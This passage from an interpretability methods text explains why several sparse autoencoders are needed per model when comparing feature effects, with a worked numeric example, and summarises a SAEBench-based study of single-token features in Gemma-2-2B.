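Training several SAEs for each model takes a lot of compute, but it is important because the measured effect can vary from one SAE to another. Suppose four SAEs for model A give effects of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 logits, and four for model B give 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. The average is higher in model A. But with only one SAE per model, a researcher could have found a larger effect in model A (1.6 against 0.6) or in model B (1.2 against 0.8). Even with four SAEs per model, the uncertainty interval for the difference will be wide, however many texts the researcher uses.

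SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can supply some of the SAEs for such a test. Cho and colleagues examined seven types from it, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the same width. Single-token features made up between 0.92 and 0.99 per cent of the features in five of them and about 0.4 per cent in the other two. Cho and colleagues note that SAEBench doesn't directly measure whether individual features are causally necessary. Two SAEs with similar benchmark scores could therefore give a feature different effects on the same prediction, and only an ablation would show the difference.
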